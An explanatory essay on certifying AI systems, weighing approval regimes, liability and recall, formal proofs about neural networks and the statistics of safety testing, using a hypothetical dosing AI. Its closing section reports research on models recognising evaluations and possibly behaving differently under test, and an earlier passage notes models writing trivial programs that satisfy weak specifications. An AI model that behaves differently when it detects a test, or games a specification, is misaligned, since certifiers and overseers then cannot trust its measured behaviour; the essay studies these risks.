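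The usual reply is to exempt small developers. This is reasonable for frontier models, which few small companies can afford to train, but it is a bad idea for the dosing AI, because an overdose is just as deadly when a small company wrote the software. The EU's AI Act instead calls for lower assessment fees for smaller providers. That probably helps less than it seems to, because the main cost of approval is the testing beforehand, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. Governments could do more by paying for shared test data, so that each startup wouldn't have to collect its own.

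Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies, because the regulator can keep track of them all. If they are right, regulators might come to prefer the concentrated market that critics warn about.

### The cost of waiting

A review delays good systems as well as bad ones. Suppose the dosing AI, if it is good, would prevent 10 deaths a month. A ten-month review would then allow 100 deaths that the system would have prevented. Suppose also that one such system in ten is bad, that a bad one would kill 500 people before anyone withdrew it, and that the review catches every bad one. On average, the review would prevent 50 deaths per system (0.1 × 500) and allow 90 (0.9 × 100), so patients would be better off without it. A five-month review would be worthwhile, because it would still prevent 50 deaths but allow only 45.

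Nobody knows the real numbers for systems like this. But examiners have a reason to be too slow, because the public will hear about patients killed by an approved system but can't identify the patients a delayed system would have saved.

Castro notes that the US aviation regulator takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, whereas AI developers often need only months to produce a new model. The comparison is a little unfair, since current proposals for frontier models mostly involve waits of weeks or months. Ball, who wants private auditors to certify developers, argues in *What Should Be Done* that even a delay of weeks matters, because developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Ball wrote this in June 2026, when he was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in the outcome.

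Ball's other argument is about safety. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with very strict safeguards, and he thinks the company could have learned to improve them only by watching many people use the model. In remarks reproduced by Encode, an AI advocacy group, Helen Toner of Georgetown University makes the related argument that a barrier to release would lengthen the period in which a company uses a model internally while outside experts can't study it. Examiners with early access could make up for some of this, but there would be far fewer of them than independent researchers.

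### Open models

Developers can't control copies of a model once anyone can download it. If the law made them responsible for every copy, many would stop publishing. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that safety rules could then concentrate AI in a few groups more powerful than any state. Howard argues that open development is safer because people with a wider range of expertise can find and counter threats. Castro adds that American approval rules wouldn't stop foreign developers from publishing models that Americans can download.

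For safety-critical uses, the law can avoid most of this problem by requiring whoever sells the finished product to get it certified. The maker of the dosing AI would need a certificate whether it had built on an open model or a closed one, and the open model's publishers would not need one. Carpenter and Ezell warn that companies that build on a model may know too little about it to test it properly. That is a reason to test the whole product thoroughly, and an open model at least lets the maker inspect the files. But this requirement would not cover someone who downloads a model to plan an attack, because that person sells no product.

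### Control over which software may run

An official who can refuse a certificate can also demand something in return for it. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, points to China, where a registration process became a licensing regime and the government can now veto AI products and their outputs. Castro thinks the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of the company's commercial models.

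The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* shows that this worry extends beyond the political right. In August 2026 the administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The centre argues that secret rules could let a president give one party early access to the latest models before an election and deny it to the other, or block one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the centre accepts that the June order against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

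The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes FDA-style approval but considers the current arrangement worse in some ways, because a formal regulator has to give public reasons and allow appeals, while Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato wants Congress to set clear limits and apply them only to significant risks. The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic said after the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). All three object more to unlimited discretion than to the power to block.

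Americans have a further legal argument, because the First Amendment generally bars the government from requiring people to get permission before they speak. The amendment might protect a chatbot that writes essays, but it is much less likely to protect a pump controller.

Machine-checked proofs would need no licensing office, so no official could refuse a license to a company because the president dislikes it. Relying on proofs would help the maker of the dosing AI more than Anthropic, because nobody can yet prove that a frontier model won't help an attacker.

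### What approval has cost in other industries

With no AI Act assessments to measure yet, the best evidence comes from medical devices, and it doesn't all favour the critics.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared the American and European markets for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open, from 2004 to 2013. European notified bodies certified only that a stent was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required evidence that it was effective, which usually meant a large clinical trial. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

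But researchers had published a clinical trial for just 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved. After a stent entered an American trial, European doctors gradually used it more, and more steadily, which suggests that they were learning from the trial. They seem to have learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked stents to patients' results. Grennan and Town estimated that the American requirements were about right, and that longer trials would have raised the total economic benefit in Europe by 5% to 8%. Their results also weaken Ball's argument that developers learn by releasing their models, at least where nobody records what happens. AI systems can log their own use, so their makers could learn faster, but someone would have to link a log of doses, for example, to patients' results for it to be of much use.

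Rogers compared types of device for which the FDA eased its rules between 1980 and 2015 with similar devices whose rules stayed the same. The table combines his results with the yearly patent figures from Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a critique of an earlier version of Rogers's study.

| Outcome | From high-risk to moderate-risk rules | From moderate-risk to low-risk rules |
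|---|---|---|
| Patents filed per year | Up by 15, from 8 | Up by 7, from 19 |
| New companies entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No significant change | Fell |

Innovation increased most among small and inexperienced companies, which supports the argument about large companies. The fall in injuries is more surprising. Rogers argues that companies that no longer needed FDA clearance also lost a legal defence that came with it, so the risk of lawsuits gave them more reason to make their products safe.

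Fiedler is less sure, because the apparent fall in injuries could partly reflect changes in reporting. The FDA's injury database started to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, around the same time as the agency eased the rules for many devices. Fiedler also doubts that the results for high-risk devices apply to others, because the FDA chose unusual ones to reclassify.

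Rogers' devices were also well established, and he warns that easing rules early can increase risk while people are still discovering how a product fails. The dosing AI is at that stage, so his results are a better argument for relaxing the rules later than for having none now.

Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the first medical device of its kind waited about 7.2 months, or 34%, longer for approval than later ones. The novelty of the technology made little difference, so part of the delay may arise because examiners haven't yet decided what evidence to ask for. Fierce Biotech, a trade news site, reports that smaller private companies made 14% of the follow-on devices in Stern's study but only 7% of the pioneering ones. Many AI systems would be the first of their kind, so this finding about delays may apply to AI better than most of the other results.

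The largest estimates come from data protection. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's privacy law took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps left, and new releases fell by 47%. Apps that would have become popular disappeared almost as fast as the rest, because developers couldn't predict which would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, without counting any benefit to their privacy.

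This is weak evidence about certification. The privacy law didn't require anyone to approve an app before release, and it also cut advertising income. It applied to any app with European users, wherever the app was made, so the researchers had no good comparison group. But the study does show that compliance costs can drive a great many small products off the market, which is a good reason not to require certificates for ordinary software.

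### Liability after harm

White House adviser David Sacks wants courts to discipline AI companies. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Lyons also prefers lawsuits, because each case shows which designs and uses cause real injuries, and industry standards can develop from the results.

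The EU will hold makers of software strictly liable from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a patient's family has to show that the dosing AI was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks recommends, but the EU is also keeping the AI Act's conformity assessments.

Sacks has some reason to fear that approval would weaken liability. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law. Legislators could prevent this for AI by stating that a certificate is no defence, although some proposals offer legal protection as a reward for certification.

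Liability works poorly against companies that can't pay. Suppose a safety feature costs $300,000 and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 million disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents $1 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a company with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the feature saves the company only $100,000 on average, too little to justify the price. Rogers found this pattern in medical devices, where safety improved mostly at larger companies. Exempting small developers from certification and relying on lawsuits instead would therefore give the least protection to patients who use the smallest companies' products.

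Even the largest company couldn't compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and a court can't undo one. Liability is suited to injuries that are limited in size and can be traced to a product, such as a single overdose.

### Self-certification and recall

Under a 1966 US law, car makers themselves certify that each car meets federal safety standards and can then sell it without the government's approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, buys some cars to test, and investigates defects. If a car is defective or doesn't meet a standard, the manufacturer has to notify the owners and fix it free of charge. In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval before selling a car. A national authority has examples of the model tested, checks that the factory can keep building it to the same design, and issues an approval that is valid across the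 EU.

Tesla's Autopilot, which helps drivers steer and control their speed, shows how recall works for software. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, more than two years later, although the repair was a software update that was quick and cheap to send over the internet. NHTSA later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part, and in 2024 it began investigating whether the update was adequate.

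Under this system, the hospital could start using the dosing AI as soon as its maker declared it compliant. If the AI turned out to be faulty, the maker could repair every pump overnight. But someone would have to notice the fault first, which is harder with overdoses than with crashes because the patients are already ill. The regulator would also need precise standards, which exist for brakes and seat belts but hardly at all for AI. And a developer can't recall a model that other people have copied.

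Companies also have less reason to produce evidence once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had completed only 26 of 85 required follow-up studies. A recall system therefore needs a regulator that does its own testing.

### Rules on use and stronger defences

Other critics would leave AI to the authorities that already regulate each industry. A medical regulator could require a nurse to confirm any unusual dose, whatever software had suggested it, while a banking regulator dealt with loans. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) supports this approach by describing AI as a system of layers, where a measure that suits one layer may be useless in another. Such rules on how AI is used are compatible with certifying the pump, but they don't help much against a general-purpose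 model that can assist an attacker, since no industry regulator is responsible for it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes filling that gap by regulating the largest developers as companies.

Castro would put more effort into making attacks fail. He argues that the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos were alarming mainly because so much important software was already insecure. He wants the government to improve cybersecurity and to fund voluntary testing of frontier models. Lyons argues that developers can act responsibly without being ordered to, and cites as proof Anthropic's choice to share Mythos only with companies working on defence. Ball would add screening of orders for synthetic DNA and better monitoring for new diseases.

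Unlike certification, these defences also work against foreign, stolen and uncertified models. But they take time to build, and a model released in the meantime may give attackers a head start. They also do nothing about accidents, so device regulators or the courts would still have to deal with the dosing AI.

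## Can the safety of an AI system be specified and proved?

Proofs appeal to people who distrust licensing, but they can replace examiners only if someone can define safety for an AI system precisely enough to prove that the system meets the definition. Tegmark and Omohundro think this is possible even for dangers such as engineered viruses. Their critics mostly accept that proofs work well for software, but doubt that anyone can prove much about patients, aircraft or people with bad intentions.

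### Proofs and the physical world

A proof applies to a mathematical description of a system. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the design of the landing computer on NASA's Perseverance rover had no errors for any permitted input. This removed one source of failure, but it did not show that the rover would land safely on Mars, because the description left out the atmosphere, the ground and the possibility that a transistor might burn out.

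Critics argue that nobody has an adequate description of the gravest dangers. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it could do inside a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, which was about the limit at the time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need measurements to start from. When Google's researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

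Harm is hard to define, too. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone attaches it to the wrong event, so no test of the image alone could determine whether it is misinformation.

Some of these problems remain even when everything is software. Russell wanted proofs that an AI system would not break into other computers. Programmers can prove that a program resists attack because they have its code. But a series of ordinary-looking requests from an AI system might trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover the software on every machine the system might contact.

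Omohundro has answered many of these arguments. He points out that engineers can design a new system whose safety is easy to prove, instead of proving things about an existing one. They also don't always need a detailed simulation. For a weight on a spring, a short proof that energy is conserved limits how far the weight can travel, without anyone tracing its motion. He adds that physicists know the laws governing everyday matter, and that engineers have tested models of bearings, bridges and circuits. An AI could translate the design rules for bridges into formal logic and prove that a new bridge follows them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the designer.

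That would be useful, but the rules for bridges assume that the designer wants the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably design one that obeyed every rule and still had a fatal weakness. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, so he wants proofs that cover every action such an adversary could take. But attackers often succeed by doing something the designers never considered. For example, they discovered that repeatedly reading certain cells in a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring cells, which is impossible in the chip's digital model. Omohundro cites this attack as a reason to model the chip's physics as well.

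His answer on DNA is more modest than his paper with Tegmark. A synthesis machine would make only sequences that a government database or a committee had approved, and the proof would show that nobody could get round this rule. The machine would not have to work out whether a sequence was harmless. This is much more practical, but the committee would still have to judge harm, so the proof would support an authority instead of replacing it. A buyer would also need to know that the physical machine matched the one in the proof, down to its wiring, and might have to take it apart to check.

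Omohundro's argument is stronger than his critics' for locks, access rules and control software, where the designers choose what the system can do, but weaker for viruses, persuasion and other harms that depend on how bodies and societies react. He goes too far when he says that nobody should expose the public to a system unless they can put provable bounds on its safety. The same rule would keep most medicines off the market, because drug companies rely on trials rather than proofs.

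### What researchers can prove about a neural network

The dosing AI falls between these cases. Nobody can write down everything that might hurt a patient, but researchers can prove some facts about a neural network by calculating limits on its output for a range of inputs at once.

Take a tiny network that sets an hourly dose *d*, in milligrams, from a patient's weight *w*, in kilograms. It has two artificial neurons, *h₁* and *h₂*, each of which gives zero whenever its sum would be negative:

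- *h₁* = max(0, *w* − 40)
- *h₂* = max(0, *w* − 60)
- *d* = 4*h₁* − 3*h₂*

The hospital wants a proof that nobody weighing between 50 and 70 kg will get more than 100 mg an hour. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the range forward one step at a time:

1. *w* − 40 is between 10 and 30, so *h₁* is too.
2. *w* − 60 is between −10 and 10, so *h₂* is between 0 and 10.
3. The dose is highest when *h₁* is as large as possible and *h₂* as small as possible, which gives 4 × 30 − 3 × 0 = 120.

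The bound is above 100, so the method does not prove the property. It has not found a dangerous dose either, because no patient can produce that combination of *h₁* and *h₂*. *h₁* reaches 30 only at 70 kg, where *h₂* is 10.

Splitting the range at 60 kg, where the second neuron switches on, solves the problem. Up to 60 kg, *h₂* is zero, so *d* = 4(*w* − 40), which is at most 80. From 60 to 70 kg both neurons are on, so *d* = 4(*w* − 40) − 3(*w* − 60) = *w* + 20, which is at most 90. The hospital now has a proof that covers every weight in the range, including those that nobody has tested.

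Larger networks need far more splitting. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off. Practical tools therefore use bounds that are quick to compute to rule out most combinations, and split only where necessary.

*Reluplex* (2017) presented an early tool that could handle networks of this size. It describes tests on 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table that took over 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, while the networks needed less than 3 megabytes. Developers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that was not enough to rule out bad advice from the networks, because their inputs vary continuously and a dangerous case could lie between two tested ones. One property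 checked with the tool was that the network will advise a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

Checking these properties originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 contest, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per tool for each combination. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Counterexamples are useful because they give engineers an exact situation in which the network goes wrong.

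The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on several of the contest's tasks.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice is right across a range of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filters for sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
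| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings break the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.8 million | Small changes to the pixels do not change the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same, for changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

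The power-grid result is encouraging because the property matters to operators, though it covers only demand close to a level with a known solution. The traffic-sign result is a warning because the tool found a way to fool the network in most cases and proved nothing in the rest. The VGG16 result shows that size alone doesn't make a proof impossible. If an image changes only slightly, most neurons can't switch on or off, so the tool has fewer cases to check.

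The vision transformers are the most relevant to modern AI, because language models are transformers too. Those in the contest are tiny compared with language models, and label only about 60% of their test images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. False proofs would also have been hard to spot, because the team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed the transformer problems, had left out most of those with counterexamples.

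In the main part of the contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Most tools report that a property holds without giving a proof, so a hospital would have to trust the tool. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof with each such result, which a separate checker could verify. Many of the tools also treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so the result can be wrong when the network is very close to breaking the rule.

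Researchers have got only a little further with language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to show that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, would keep predicting the same next word when the numbers representing its input changed very slightly. At one setting, it succeeded for 40% of the 50 inputs tested. These results are not strict proofs. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor, which the researchers set at 2 because tests then found no false assurances. Frontier models are vastly larger than GPT-2, and a hospital would want to know much more about one than whether slight changes to its input alter the next word.

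### Why a robust network can still be unsafe

Most of the image properties in the table are examples of local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image don't change the label the network gives it. For an image *x* and a maximum change ε, the network must give the same label to *x* and to every image whose pixels are all within ε of those in *x*.

A network that reports no runway in every picture has perfect local robustness. Researchers usually avoid this problem by starting with images that the network labels correctly, but the proof still covers only images very close to those. A new photograph of a runway in fog will differ from all of them by far more than ε. The proof helps against an attacker who makes tiny changes to a known image, which is a real danger but a small part of what can go wrong during a landing approach.

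Making a network more robust can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues' report includes networks that developers trained to be easy to verify. On a standard set of small photographs, one of them labelled 84% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it robust on 66% when each pixel might change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, labelled 57% correctly and was provably robust on 35%. A buyer who insisted on proof against larger changes could therefore end up with a network that makes more mistakes in ordinary use.

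The ACAS Xu properties are better, because they describe sensible advice over a wide range of situations. But each one concerns a single run of a network, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions. The aircraft turns, both aircraft move, and a second later the system gives new advice, which may contradict the last. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked this whole loop. They started from every position that counted as a collision, with the two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they worked out where the aircraft could have been and whether the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. If they could trace a collision back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, about 11 miles apart, the system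 had failed.

Bak and Tran found collisions even though their assumptions favoured the networks. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed instantly, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. Under stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they proved that a modified version of the networks, which rounds its inputs to a fixed grid, was safe. So the method can produce a useful guarantee as well as find faults, at least when the physics is this simple.

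The same gap exists on the ward. The tiny network never gives more than 90 mg an hour to anyone between 50 and 70 kg, but a nurse might enter a child's weight incorrectly, or the pump might keep running after the patient's kidneys have failed. A proof about the whole loop would need a model of the nurse, the pump and the kidneys.

### Cheaper proofs and the missing specification

Writing proofs used to be so laborious that few companies tried, but AI has changed this quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on vericoding, which means writing a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Rust and Lean. The success rates that Tegmark reported (82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean) come from this work, and count a task as solved if any of nine models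 solved it. The best single model solved 68%, 31% and 18%.

Proving existing programs correct was easier. On an older set of Dafny programs, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% a little over a year later, and about 96% of the programs were solved by at least one of the models. Most of the vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, much less than the software in a hospital pump. But the models had only five attempts at most tasks and no special training. Newer models are also far more capable, as the much longer AI-written proof about a compiler shows.

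Given the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, finding proofs is unlikely to remain the main obstacle. AI may well be able to prove a property or find a counterexample once people state it precisely, but nobody has yet done so for safe dosing.

Some programs have short, complete specifications. One of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks is to add two numbers written as strings of 0s and 1s. The result must be another string of 0s and 1s, and its value must equal the sum of the two inputs. Those two conditions are the complete specification. A specification for safe dosing would have to cover allergies, other medicines, failing organs and faulty readings, and also say how much pain is acceptable to avoid a small risk of overdose. Doctors disagree about that tradeoff, and more computing can't settle it because the answer doesn't follow from logic alone.

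Even for simple programs, the specifications were often wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in almost a quarter of the sample, the computer had correctly checked a proof of something other than what the original author intended. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models wrote trivial programs that satisfied it. This suggests that bad specifications could become more dangerous as proofs become easier to produce, because a capable AI will find the easiest program that passes, which may be useless or harmful.

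Omohundro expects AI to help here too, by turning textbooks, manuals and scientific papers into formal models. That should work reasonably well where experts have already written down precise rules, as they have for electrical circuits. In medicine, safe dosing depends heavily on the judgement of ward staff. An AI could draft a specification from the published guidelines and find contradictions in it, but pharmacists and doctors would still have to decide whether it left anything out.

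### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, in a 2024 position paper, proposed a framework that tries to deal with the physical world directly. They call it guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

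For the dosing AI, a very simple world model could describe how fast patients clear the drug from their blood. If a pump delivers *d* milligrams an hour and the body clears the drug from *c* litres of blood an hour, the concentration eventually settles at *d* / *c*. Suppose that in the world model every adult on the ward clears at least 3 litres an hour, and that the specification allows at most 30 mg per litre. The tiny network never gives more than 90 mg an hour to patients in its weight range, so the concentration settles at no more than 90 / 3 = 30 mg per litre, and the verifier can prove that the network meets the specification.

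A patient with failing kidneys might clear only 2 litres an hour. At 90 mg an hour, the concentration would rise to 45 mg per litre. The proof would still be valid, but the world model would be wrong about this patient.

The framework also allows probabilistic guarantees. If at most 1 in 10,000 patients in the world model clear less than 3 litres an hour, the verifier could prove that at most 1 in 10,000 would exceed the limit. That figure would have to come from patient records. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that guarantees depend on such data. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

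This is still better than an unexplained safety score. The assumption about kidneys is written down, so a doctor can object to it before anyone connects the pump. The hospital could also test each patient's kidneys and refuse to use the AI when the result falls outside the range the model covers. Someone still has to think of kidneys in the first place, so the framework makes an examiner's work easier to check but doesn't replace the examiner.

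In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools for this approach and try them on practical problems. Good tools would make world models easier to write and proofs easier to check, but only experience with a system in use can show that the models include the things that hurt people.

Aviation has come closest to providing that experience. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used formal proof to check part of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The FAA has since adopted ACAS X. Their proof assumed that aircraft follow the advice and have no mechanical faults, and they needed simulations to examine many of the problems it uncovered. The system they checked gets its advice from a table, so the proof is only indirect evidence about neural networks.

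A fair test would need a learned system that is in everyday use, can kill when it fails, and has a proved property that its makers published before deployment. Hospitals could run pumps with and without the proved dosing AI and investigate every serious overdose. If the ordinary pumps caused 50 overdoses per 100,000 patients and the pumps with the proved AI caused 5, the property would evidently cover most of the harm, and Omohundro's side would have a strong case for extending the method. If the pumps with the proved AI caused 45, mainly because of incorrect patient weights and failing kidneys, the property would miss most of the harm, and the critics would be right even if the proof had no errors.

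## Can testing justify a certificate, and for how long?

When nobody can prove that an AI system is safe, certifiers have to rely on tests. Tests are good at finding common failures, because a system that gives one patient in 20 a bad dose will soon do so in a trial. But in safety-critical settings, serious failures should be far rarer than that, so even a perfect test score may be very weak evidence that the system is safe enough.

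### What a perfect score establishes

Suppose the dosing AI treats *n* patients in a trial without a serious overdose, and let *p* be the unknown chance of one for each patient. If the patients are independent of each other and typical of those the AI will treat later, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The certifier wants the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, known as the 95% upper bound:

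1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* × *p* ≈ 3.
4. Therefore *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 patients without an overdose, the upper bound on the overdose rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the AI would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the trial without an overdose. To support a target of one serious overdose per 10,000 patients, the trial would need 30,000 patients and no overdoses. A single overdose raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients, so the trial would then need about 47,000 patients.

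Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, to show this by testing, the manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft about 340 years of non-stop flying. Any significant change to the software would restart the count. Regulators therefore don't ask for a measured failure rate for software, but rely instead on the traceable requirements and other checks in DO-178C.

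Cars pose the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers in the United States. In 2013, crashes there caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven.

| What the test has to establish, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
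|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. If the cars were in fact 20% safer, testing that stopped at 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing it. The human benchmark also changes over time. In 1994, the American traffic death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

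Driverless taxi fleets now have far more than 100 cars, so they could drive the required miles in fewer years, but the number of miles is the same. Even 5,000 cars would need about ten years to drive 11 billion miles, and they would carry paying passengers for most of them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't establish safety before the public uses the cars. Their figures are much more encouraging for injuries, which are common enough for a company to measure.

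### Prior evidence, simulation and redundancy

Suppose a certifier knew nothing about a system before its trial and considered every overdose rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *n* patients without an overdose, the chance that the next *n* would also avoid one is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1). After 30,000 such patients, the chance of no overdose in the next 30,000 would be only about 50%. A certifier usually has some prior information. If an earlier version had already treated 270,000 patients without an overdose, and the certifier counted them too, the chance would rise to about 91%. But this assumes that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and retraining a network can make it worse for some patients while improving its average performance.

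Testers can also concentrate on the dangerous cases. Suppose that only patients with failing kidneys are at risk of an overdose, and that they make up 1% of the ward. A target of 1 in 10,000 for all patients then becomes 1 in 100 for this group, and 300 clean trials on kidney patients would be as informative as 30,000 on everyone. But those 300 trials are not enough if the AI also overdoses patients for a reason nobody considered. Simulation has the same weakness. A computer can generate a billion patients overnight, but only with the illnesses and equipment faults that its programmers included, so the failure rate it measures may not match that of a real ward.

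Redundancy seems to offer the largest gain. If two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, engineers can test each in 300,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, ten times better than the aviation target. But if 1% of the failures on one computer also disable the other, both fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 times worse than the target. Ruling that out by testing alone would take the original three billion hours.

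Two neural networks trained on the same records are likely to make mistakes about the same patients, so a hospital shouldn't treat them as independent. A simple dose limit in the pump, which engineers can prove correct, is a better backup because it works differently, though it catches only doses above the limit.

### When the ward differs from the trial

All these calculations assume that the trial resembles real use. Suppose the AI overdoses 1 in 200 patients with failing kidneys and nobody else. On a ward where they make up 1% of patients, the overall rate is 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. If the hospital moves the pump to its kidney unit, the rate rises to 1 in 200, 50 times the limit. A hash of the model's file would still match the certificate, because the model hasn't changed.

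The certificate therefore needs to state which patients the trial covered, and the pump should either not treat other patients or alert a pharmacist. This works for known differences such as age or kidney function. If a laboratory changes its blood-testing equipment and the readings shift slightly without anyone telling the AI's maker, this restriction doesn't help, and only data from the ward would reveal the shift.

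### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a small dosing network, a general-purpose model can sometimes distinguish a trial from a real patient. This matters if the maker has built the dosing AI on such a model, or if a government wants to certify the model itself.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes recent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A certifier can therefore no longer assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If its behavior differs, more tests will only measure its test behavior more precisely, without showing how it behaves in use. The figure doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, since a model might consider the same question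 during real work.

Models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge which of the two each of 746 transcripts came from. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. The study measured what models can do when a researcher asks them, so it doesn't show how often they act on this ability.

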